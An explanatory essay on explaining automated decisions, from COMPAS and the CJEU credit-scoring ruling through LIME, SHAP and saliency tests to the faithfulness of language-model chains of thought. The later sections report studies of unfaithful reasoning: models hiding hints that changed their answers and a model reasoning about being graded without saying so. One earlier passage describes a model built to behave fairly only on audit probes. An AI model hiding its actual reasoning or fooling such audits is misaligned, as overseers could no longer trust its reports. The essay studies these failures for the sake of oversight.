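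The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to warn the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warnings also had to state that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population and that it was not designed for sentencing.

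A judge who reads these warnings learns that she should be cautious, but not whether the score in front of her is likely to be too high or too low, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, which Abrahamson would have allowed.

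Secrecy was the main obstacle to Loomis's complaint about accuracy. According to Northpointe's guide, the score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the conditions of release, and education and work record. This is an additive model, like a credit scorecard. With the weights, Loomis's lawyer could have shown how much each item added to Loomis's score and argued, for example, that age at first arrest counted for too much. The lawyer could also have checked the arithmetic, which can't be done from a list of questions and answers alone.

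Loomis also objected that the score described a group, which publishing the weights would not have changed. The court partly accepted this point but held that the sentence was still an individual one because the judge had weighed the score with everything else he knew about Loomis. That is a reason to give the score less influence, but it does not make the score easier to dispute.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

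In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that her credit was not good enough. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports a court's final decision that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it could not.

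CK then tried to have the decision enforced, but the responsible authority in Vienna thought the company had already told her enough, so she appealed. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what an explanation must contain and what should happen when a company claims the information is a trade secret.

The Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which data it used and how. The Court held that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would be enough, because she needs a concise explanation that she can understand. It suggested that a company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

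The Court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation she could follow, and that publishing the algorithm would not have given her one. Companies also benefit, because they can explain a score without giving competitors the formula.

The Court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A member state may not make a general rule that trade secrets always prevail. The Court left the Vienna judges to apply the ruling to CK's case.

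A company that uses a neural network can still follow the suggestion about different data by changing one fact and running the model again. But, as with the two networks for checking salaries, this does not reveal the steps between input and output. It remains unclear whether a company that can report only how the result changes has explained the principles it "actually applied".

Some researchers doubt that the judgment will help applicants much in practice. SmarterArticles cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong. Knowing that a higher income would have produced a better score helps an applicant in CK's position if she can earn more, but it does not help her show that the company misjudged her on the income she has.

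Confidential disclosure to a judge also helps more when a scoring method is secret than when it is unintelligible. A judge can read a scorecard, decide how much CK needs to know and tell her. But if the company uses a neural network, the judge receives several hundred or several million weights and, even with an expert's help, may be unable to find the reasons CK should be given.

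## Explanations produced after the output

A lender that wants to keep its neural network can still try to give applicants reasons, usually by running a separate procedure that produces a post hoc explanation of each output. Fidelity is how often a simpler model standing in for the network gives the same outputs. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the output. High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, the two networks for checking salaries give the same output for every applicant, but a description of one network's steps is false of the other.

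### Turning a network into rules

From the late 1980s, researchers tried to translate trained networks into if-then rules. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, illustrate the task with a network that has five yes-or-no inputs and no hidden layer. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the network answers yes if the weights of the true inputs add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely. Under one of them, the network answers yes whenever inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false, because inputs 1 and 2 add up to 10 and inputs 3 and 4 cannot reduce the total.

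Such rules quickly become harder to find as networks grow. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 30 inputs allow 3³⁰ possible rules, or about 206 trillion. Some methods shorten the search by deriving rules for each hidden unit and then combining them. These methods treat every unit as on or off, although many hidden units take values in between.

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided the hidden units altogether. Their program, TREPAN, uses only the network's outputs to grow a decision tree, which is a series of questions about a case in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The procedure has six steps:

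1. Run the network on its training cases and record its output for each one in place of the true outcome.
2. Make up more cases by choosing a random value for each input, in proportion to how common the values are in the training data, and run the network on these too.
3. Choose the question that best separates the cases by the network's output. A question can combine several facts, such as "Are at least two of these three statements true?"
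4. For each open branch, multiply the share of all cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. Extend the branch with the highest result, using new made-up cases that fit the answers so far.
5. Stop extending a branch when the network gives nearly all its cases the same output. Stop altogether when the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.
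6. Compare the finished tree with the network on held-out cases. The percentage on which they agree is the tree's fidelity.

Ordinary tree programs have fewer and fewer real cases to learn from as the branches divide. TREPAN avoids this problem by adding made-up cases, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before it selects each question. But it generates the value of each input separately, so some of the made-up cases may describe people who could not exist.

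Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four sets of data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting records in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

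TREPAN's trees were more accurate than ordinary trees on every task, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. They were also small, with 10 questions on the protein task compared with 155 in the ordinary tree.

A doctor could read the heart-disease tree, which had about 12 questions, and dispute any of them. If the hospital made diagnoses with the tree instead of the network, those questions would be the actual steps, but accuracy would be about three percentage points lower. The tree is less convincing as an explanation of the network, because its fidelity of 94.1% means that the two gave different answers for about 18 of the 303 patients.

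### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose a lender's network approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 100. The lender builds a tree that agrees with the network on 950 applicants:

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 900 | 0 |
| Network refuses | 50 | 50 |

The tree's fidelity is 95%, but it would have approved half the applicants the network refused. The lender must give these applicants reasons, and the tree contains no reason for refusing them. Because the network refused only 10% of applicants, a tree that approved everyone would still have a fidelity of 90%.

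Reporting fidelity separately for refusals would reveal the problem, because the figure would be 50%. *NN2Rules* (2022) similarly measures fidelity on the cases the network gets wrong, since people often use explanations to understand a model's errors.

TREPAN's way of choosing branches can also leave unusual applicants with a poor explanation. If 20% of applicants reach a branch where the tree disagrees with the network 5% of the time, the branch's priority is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010. If 1% of applicants reach a branch where the tree disagrees with the network 50% of the time, its priority is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. TREPAN extends the more common branch first. If the tree reaches its size limit before TREPAN extends the other branch, it will still disagree with the network on about half of the unusual applicants.

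The 50 applicants whom both the tree and the network refuse may still get the wrong reason. Suppose the tree refuses everyone with two missed payments. One of these applicants also has heavy debts, and the network would have refused her for the debts alone. The tree's decision matches the network's, so its fidelity score does not drop, but clearing up her payment record would not get her the loan.

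### Reason codes from a stand-in model

A lender could also use logistic regression as its stand-in and take reason codes from it as easily as from a scorecard. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tested this on American credit files in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a paper for a credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh. They all worked for Equifax, which sells a rival product called NeuroDecision, a neural network constrained so that each input can move the score in only one direction. The paper compares reason codes taken directly from a NeuroDecision network with those from a logistic regression on the same 30 inputs.

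Even the scores differed considerably. Among consumers the network scored at 400 on a scale up to 999, the stand-in's scores ranged from 348 to 563. One input affected the stand-in's scores in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. The researchers also listed the four main reasons each consumer lost points under each model, and the two lists differed for 95% of consumers.

For one consumer, the main reason for the network's score was the number of debts that had gone to collection. The main reason for the stand-in's score was how much of her card limit she was using, which was not among the network's four reasons. If she paid down her cards, the score the lender used might change little.

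The 95% figure overstates how badly the stand-in performs because it includes lists with the same reasons in a different order. Another consumer's lists had no reason in common, but they had similar ones: one included occurrences of 30-day delinquency and the other the number of accounts 30 days delinquent. The network's own list also depends on how its reasons are ranked. McBurnett and colleagues measured from the maximum score, and measuring from the average could have changed the order, as it did for the scorecard. They concede that a logistic regression with enough added terms might reproduce the network's scores, though they think building one would take an unknown amount of time.

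Equifax has a commercial reason to criticise stand-ins, but the comparison still supports the narrower point that a stand-in with the same inputs and broadly similar scores can produce different reasons for many people. A lender therefore cannot assume that the reason codes are accurate just because the scores are close.

### LIME's local stand-ins

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For each case, LIME builds a new stand-in that has to match the original model only on similar cases.

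LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits an additive model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy of the original case, f(z) is the original model's output for it, and g(z) is the stand-in's output. π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original case, so errors on them count for more. The user also limits how many inputs g may use, and g's weights on those inputs are the explanation.

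The salary check shows how much the choice of π can matter. For the applicant who reports a salary without payments (s = 1, p = 0), the output is 1. Changing either fact alone would give 0, and changing both would give 1 again. If LIME gives almost no importance to the copy with both facts changed, the best stand-in is s − p, where reporting a salary has a weight of +1 and having payments has a weight of −1. If LIME gives all four combinations equal importance, the best stand-in is a constant 0.5, and both weights are zero. The user has to decide how quickly importance should fall with distance, and the applicant's file does not determine that choice.

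Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful additive explanation may not exist if a model's behaviour is too complicated even close to the case. LIME can at least estimate how well the stand-in matches the model on the altered copies and show the user the result. However, the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. An applicant could get different reasons if the lender ran LIME twice.

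### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost or gain among the players who produced it. To apply them to a model, an analyst starts from a baseline case and replaces its facts with the applicant's one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when its turn comes. The credit can depend on the order, so the analyst averages over every possible order:

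φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's output at that point. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

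*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction in the same form, as a base value plus a credit for each input. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within this form. The credits must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. They called their version SHAP.

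For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP credit is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. This matches the scorecard method that measures points from the average. The method is less straightforward when inputs interact. The table below gives the Shapley values for the salary check, for the applicant with a reported salary and no payments:

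| Baseline applicant | Baseline output | Credit for reporting a salary | Credit for having no payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No salary, no payments | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Salary and payments | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payments but no salary | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with someone who has no reported salary and no payments, the applicant differs only in reporting a salary, so the salary gets all the credit. Compared with someone who has both, she differs only in having no payments, so their absence gets all the credit. Compared with someone who has payments but no reported salary, she differs in both facts. Changing the salary first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and changing the payments then returns it to 1, so the salary gets −1 and the payments get +1. Changing the payments first reverses these credits, so each fact's average credit over the two orders is zero.

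The lender could therefore tell her that it checked her application because she reported a salary, because her statements showed no payments, or because of neither. All three explanations are based on correct Shapley values for the same output. If the lender averages over many baselines, it still has to choose which ones to include. If 80% of its other applicants have both a reported salary and payments on their statements, and 20% have neither, having no payments gets a credit of 0.8 and reporting a salary gets 0.2. With the opposite mix, the credits are reversed.

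Sundararajan and Najmi argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that this variety makes the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice. The proof applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that even a baseline of all zeros can mislead, because zero may have no special meaning for an input. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the absent values: drawing them at random from the data, drawing them from people who share the applicant's known values, or following a causal model of how the facts affect one another.

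Drawing values at random can create impossible applicants. Drawing them from similar people avoids this, but can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the other seven all got credit because of how they were related to those three in the data. A lender that used this version could wrongly conclude that its model used an applicant's sex.

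LIME and these forms of SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they would give the same explanations for both salary networks. *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (Nalborski, 2025) calls the methods "questionable" because they ignore a network's internals. Nalborski works for FICO, which sells its own alternative, but the criticism is accurate. The paper also shows why writing a reason for every state of a hidden unit is impractical. If each input can push the unit down, push it up or have little effect, a unit with six inputs has 3⁶ = 729 possible states.

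### Tests of faithfulness

Explanations for image networks are often heat maps highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back. This destroyed the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that had described its reasons should have changed.

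The maps that did change included gradient maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a network.

Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a viewer could easily have taken for a sensible explanation.

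Failing these tests does not prove that a saliency method is unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on composite images in which only one object determined the correct label. Passing is even weaker evidence that a method is reliable, because a map can change with the weights and be wrong both before and after.

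Another way to look for unfaithful explanations is to compare several for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

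Krishna and colleagues measured such disagreements among six explanation methods on four datasets. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of top reasons that two lists have in common. For the Equifax consumer with debts in collection, the network's list and the stand-in's list shared two of four reasons, so their feature agreement was 0.5. The researchers found frequent disagreement across several kinds of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

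Explanation methods may disagree because they answer different questions, so disagreement does not prove that every explanation is wrong. But a company can also design a model so that these methods produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, showed in 2020 that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP to make a biased model appear fair. Both methods run the model on artificial cases. If the model can distinguish these from real applicants, a dishonest developer can make it treat the artificial cases fairly and still discriminate against the real applicants.

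### What feature credits cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) examines what a user can infer from such credits about a model's behaviour. Its results cover complete and linear methods, including SHAP. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, in a model that only adds separate contributions from each input, each input's credit depends only on that input's contribution.

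A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 euros, the baseline income is 20,000, and two models give these scores:

| Income | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 50 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 80 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 70 | 70 |
| 50,000 | 80 | 60 |

A complete method has to give her income a credit of 70 − 50 = 20 in both models. Earning more would raise her score in model A and lower it in model B. She cannot tell from the credit of 20 which will happen, because it depends only on her score and the baseline's, not on how the model scores incomes just above hers.

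Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for a wide range of models, including neural networks of reasonable size. No way of reading the credits alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output, or whether the input matters at all near the applicant's value. In the salary check, the baseline with payments but no salary gives both facts zero credit, although changing either one would reverse the decision.

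These are worst-case results. They do not apply to linear models, and a constraint like Equifax's would rule out model B if higher income could only raise the score. A particular network may also behave more like model A. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered cases to find out. For the applicant, this means entering 45,000 and then 50,000 and comparing the scores.

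*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports another impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but shows that crediting groups of inputs can solve the problem. For the salary check, a group containing both facts gets a credit of 1 whether the baseline has both or neither. This credit is more stable, but the applicant learns only that the combination mattered.

### Auditing explanations

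Some recent work audits the explanations themselves. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied networks that look for defects in maps of silicon wafers. They erased the pixels that each heat map ranked as most important and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. A low score means confidence fell quickly, so the pixels probably did matter.

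One network scored 0.211 with a heat map built from its own attention values, while three others scored between 0.432 and 0.525 with GradCAM maps. But the ranking reversed when the researchers blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. As with Shapley values, the result depended on what replaced the missing information. Jia and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the network, the explanation method and the test together. They recommend that anyone who uses heat maps in practice also report measured faithfulness scores, results from a method that works on any model, and exactly how the test altered the pixels.

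They also tried RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. It scored about 0.1 on every network, better than any method that used the network's internals. The test may favour RISE because both hide parts of the image, but the result fits Bilodeau's advice to query the model directly.

Turning credits into sentences can introduce new errors. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, cite an audit of credit-scoring explanations in which a language model reversed the direction of some credits when it put them into words. Their own system estimates how much advanced mathematics courses affect a student's chance of going to college and explains the estimate in plain language. They checked every explanation against the figures it was supposed to describe, and 98.8% passed.

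This audit can detect when an explanation misstates its figures, but not when the figures themselves are wrong. In simulations, most of the remaining error came from the original statistical estimate, which the language model repeated in fluent prose. The design usefully reports a remainder, the part of the estimate that the listed factors do not explain. In an example from the paper, a probability of 0.31 consists of an average of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong mathematics results, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus a remainder of 0.01. SHAP has no remainder because its credits must add up exactly.

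### Finding faults in a model

Post hoc explanations are most useful to people who can check them. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the data that would not help classify posts from elsewhere.

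LIME highlighted a suspicious word, and the researchers could confirm the problem by counting how often the word appeared in each group. The explanation therefore did not have to be perfectly faithful to be useful. A bank's reviewer can similarly use SHAP to choose which of several hundred inputs to investigate, then test them by changing their values and rerunning the model.

An explanation can also reveal a fault by looking absurd. In one of Equifax's comparisons, a network without the constraints gave a consumer a higher score for having more money past due. McBurnett and colleagues call the resulting reasons nonsensical, but a faithful explanation of that network should look nonsensical. A lender that saw it before launch could fix the model, and if the explanation were wrong, the lender would lose an afternoon of testing. A refused applicant who gets the same explanation in a letter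 usually has no access to the model, so she may spend months acting on it before she finds out it is wrong.

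## Written reasoning and internal tracing in language models

A language model can write out its reasons before its answer. It is a large neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If a model assessing a loan writes "her debts are 60% of her income", that sentence can influence the decision it writes afterward. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Reasoning models get extra training to write long chains, usually in a separate thinking text before the answer.

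An applicant refused by a language model could read its chain of thought and object to a step, which she could not do with the values of hidden units. But hidden units compute every token in that chain, and they can determine the decision without using the written steps. A sentence about her debts may have led to the refusal, or it may just be the kind of sentence that usually precedes one. The text looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to run experiments to tell which is true.

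### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in the prompts they gave to language models, such as making (A) the correct option in every worked example. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave arguments about the question and did not mention the cues.

In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning was not necessarily more complete.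 Further training that rewarded only correct answers made the models include the hint slightly more often, but the improvement then stopped.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs with the five hints that were in words. Young used two methods to decide whether the chain of thought in these runs acknowledged the hint. In the first, another language model judged whether the argument depended on the hint. The second counted a chain as acknowledging the hint if it contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

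| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data file lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
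| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A chain that notes the opinion and then argues for the same answer on scientific grounds would pass the phrase test, but the judge might decide that the argument did not depend on the opinion. It is not obvious which method is right, because a reader of the chain learns that the hint was there but not that it changed the answer.

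According to the judge, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in other situations, but in every version of the test, some chains left out something that influenced the answer.

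Some of these omissions may not be real. With four options, a model that is unsure may switch to the hinted one by chance, in which case its chain omits nothing. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The test also depends on models following hints, and newer Claude models do so much less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Their chains still show signs of being incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned about being graded without writing it down, and that its reasoning text was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

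The final answer, which may be all a customer or patient sees, leaves out more than the thinking text does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the thinking text and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. When a model gave the hinted answer, both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the thinking text did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never used these words in 819 answers, although they appeared in 93% of its thinking texts. The method is crude, because a word such as "source" can appear for other reasons, and a long thinking text has more chances than a short answer to contain such a word.

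Chains of thought can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard test questions. If a model answers yes both to "Is this river longer than that one?" and to the reverse question, and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

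### Changing the written steps

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still contain steps that helped produce the answer. To find out whether steps matter, researchers alter them and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. Whether the answer changed depended heavily on the task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer from a chain that contained errors.

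*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each written step moved a model towards its final answer. Among wrong answers, ordinary models had committed to the answer before they began to write in 1–3% of responses, and a reasoning model had done so in 12.4%. The models usually made their mistakes while writing, so there is some reason to look for those mistakes in the text. But when the prompt suggested an answer, the small reasoning model mostly wrote steps that made no real difference. The same model's written steps can therefore contribute to its answer on one question and have little effect on another.

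Training also affects whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Rewarding correct answers taught the model to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, but it seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made it mention the hints much more often. *CRoS* reports that a reward designed to make the answer depend on the written steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

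### The Why2Speak experiment

Explicit reasoning can also make a model less accurate. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and has to decide at each point whether to speak, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model that can work with or without a chain of thought. The error rates they report for 400 test points correspond to the following counts:

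| Version of the model | Spoke when it should have (out of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't have (out of 362) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no chain of thought | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Original, with chain of thought | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Trained to decide directly | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |

The score, macro-F1, has a maximum of 1 and gives speaking and silence equal weight, even though silence is usually correct. Without a chain of thought, the original model spoke at almost every point, which made it useless. Writing out its reasoning made it selective, but it missed 22 of the 38 moments when it should have spoken. The version trained to decide directly missed only three, but it produced no reasoning to inspect.

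The comparison is somewhat unfair to explicit reasoning, because only the direct version had benefited from training on this task. Mendi and Bent also tried to train the reasoning version. Its score rose to 0.549 with one method and fell to 0.520 with another, but both differences were within the normal variation between training runs. The reasoning version's lower accuracy may therefore be partly due to the available training methods. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because there were only 38 moments to find.

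To test whether the decision came from the written reasoning, Mendi and Bent also trained a simple classifier to predict the decision from the values of the hidden units. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, hardly better than a classifier given only the text of the conversation (0.631). After the reasoning, it scored 0.976. In the direct version, the classifier could already predict the decision almost perfectly from the prompt. The reasoning version therefore seems to have reached its decision while it was writing.

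Cutting the written reasoning short changed many decisions, but this does not prove that its content mattered. Filling the gap with neutral text of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. When Mendi and Bent kept the first half of the real reasoning and removed the rest, the decisions were closer to the original ones than with the filler, by a modest but statistically reliable margin. An auditor who reads this reasoning sees only part of what influenced the decision.

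### Tracing the hidden units

Experiments on the text cannot show what the hidden units are doing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method Anthropic developed to examine them directly. Because each hidden unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, the method replaces these units with a much larger set of new ones, called features, and aims for each to represent one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. Features in this sense are inside the network, unlike the input features that SHAP gives credit to. The method has six steps:

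1. Train the features to reproduce what the ordinary hidden units contribute at each layer, with only a few features active at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Wherever the features do not match the original values, add an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection.
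4. Remove the features and connections that have little effect on the output.
5. Read texts in which the remaining features are active, label the features and group those with similar roles.
6. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether its output changes as expected.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer as "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using features that in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

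Suppressing features in the original model showed that the diagram was broadly correct, but not precise enough to predict every result. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which was about the right size but had the wrong last digit, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

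The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the trace contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do addition through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions. The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation was post hoc rather than a chain of thought. If the model had written out the carrying first, those steps might have helped produce the answer.

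Two other traces tested chains of thought. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and its features showed it computing the square root of 64, as it had written. The second used a harder problem, five times the cosine of 23,423, and the user claimed to have worked out an answer of 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. Its features showed it dividing 4 by 5, and it then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the chain consistently ended at the new figure. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses the same kind of tracing on selected parts of a chain to detect unfaithful reasoning.

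### How much a trace recovers

A small research model with features in place of the ordinary hidden units, and no error nodes, chose the same next token as the original model in about half of the test cases. Adding error nodes, which nobody can interpret, makes the outputs match exactly, but only because these nodes absorb whatever the features fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

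Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured how much of the influence in a trace passes through features. In one example, features supplied 80% of the input to the steps that mattered (the completeness score), but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node (the replacement score). The replacement score is lower because gaps compound along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, they account for 64% of a two-step path and 51% of a three-step path. A newer design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. These scores come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but more than a third of the influence still passed through error nodes.

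The method also leaves out part of the network. Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one part of a text to another. A trace shows what information moved but not why the model moved it, so in the cosine example it could not explain why the model used the user's figure at all. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a trace took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

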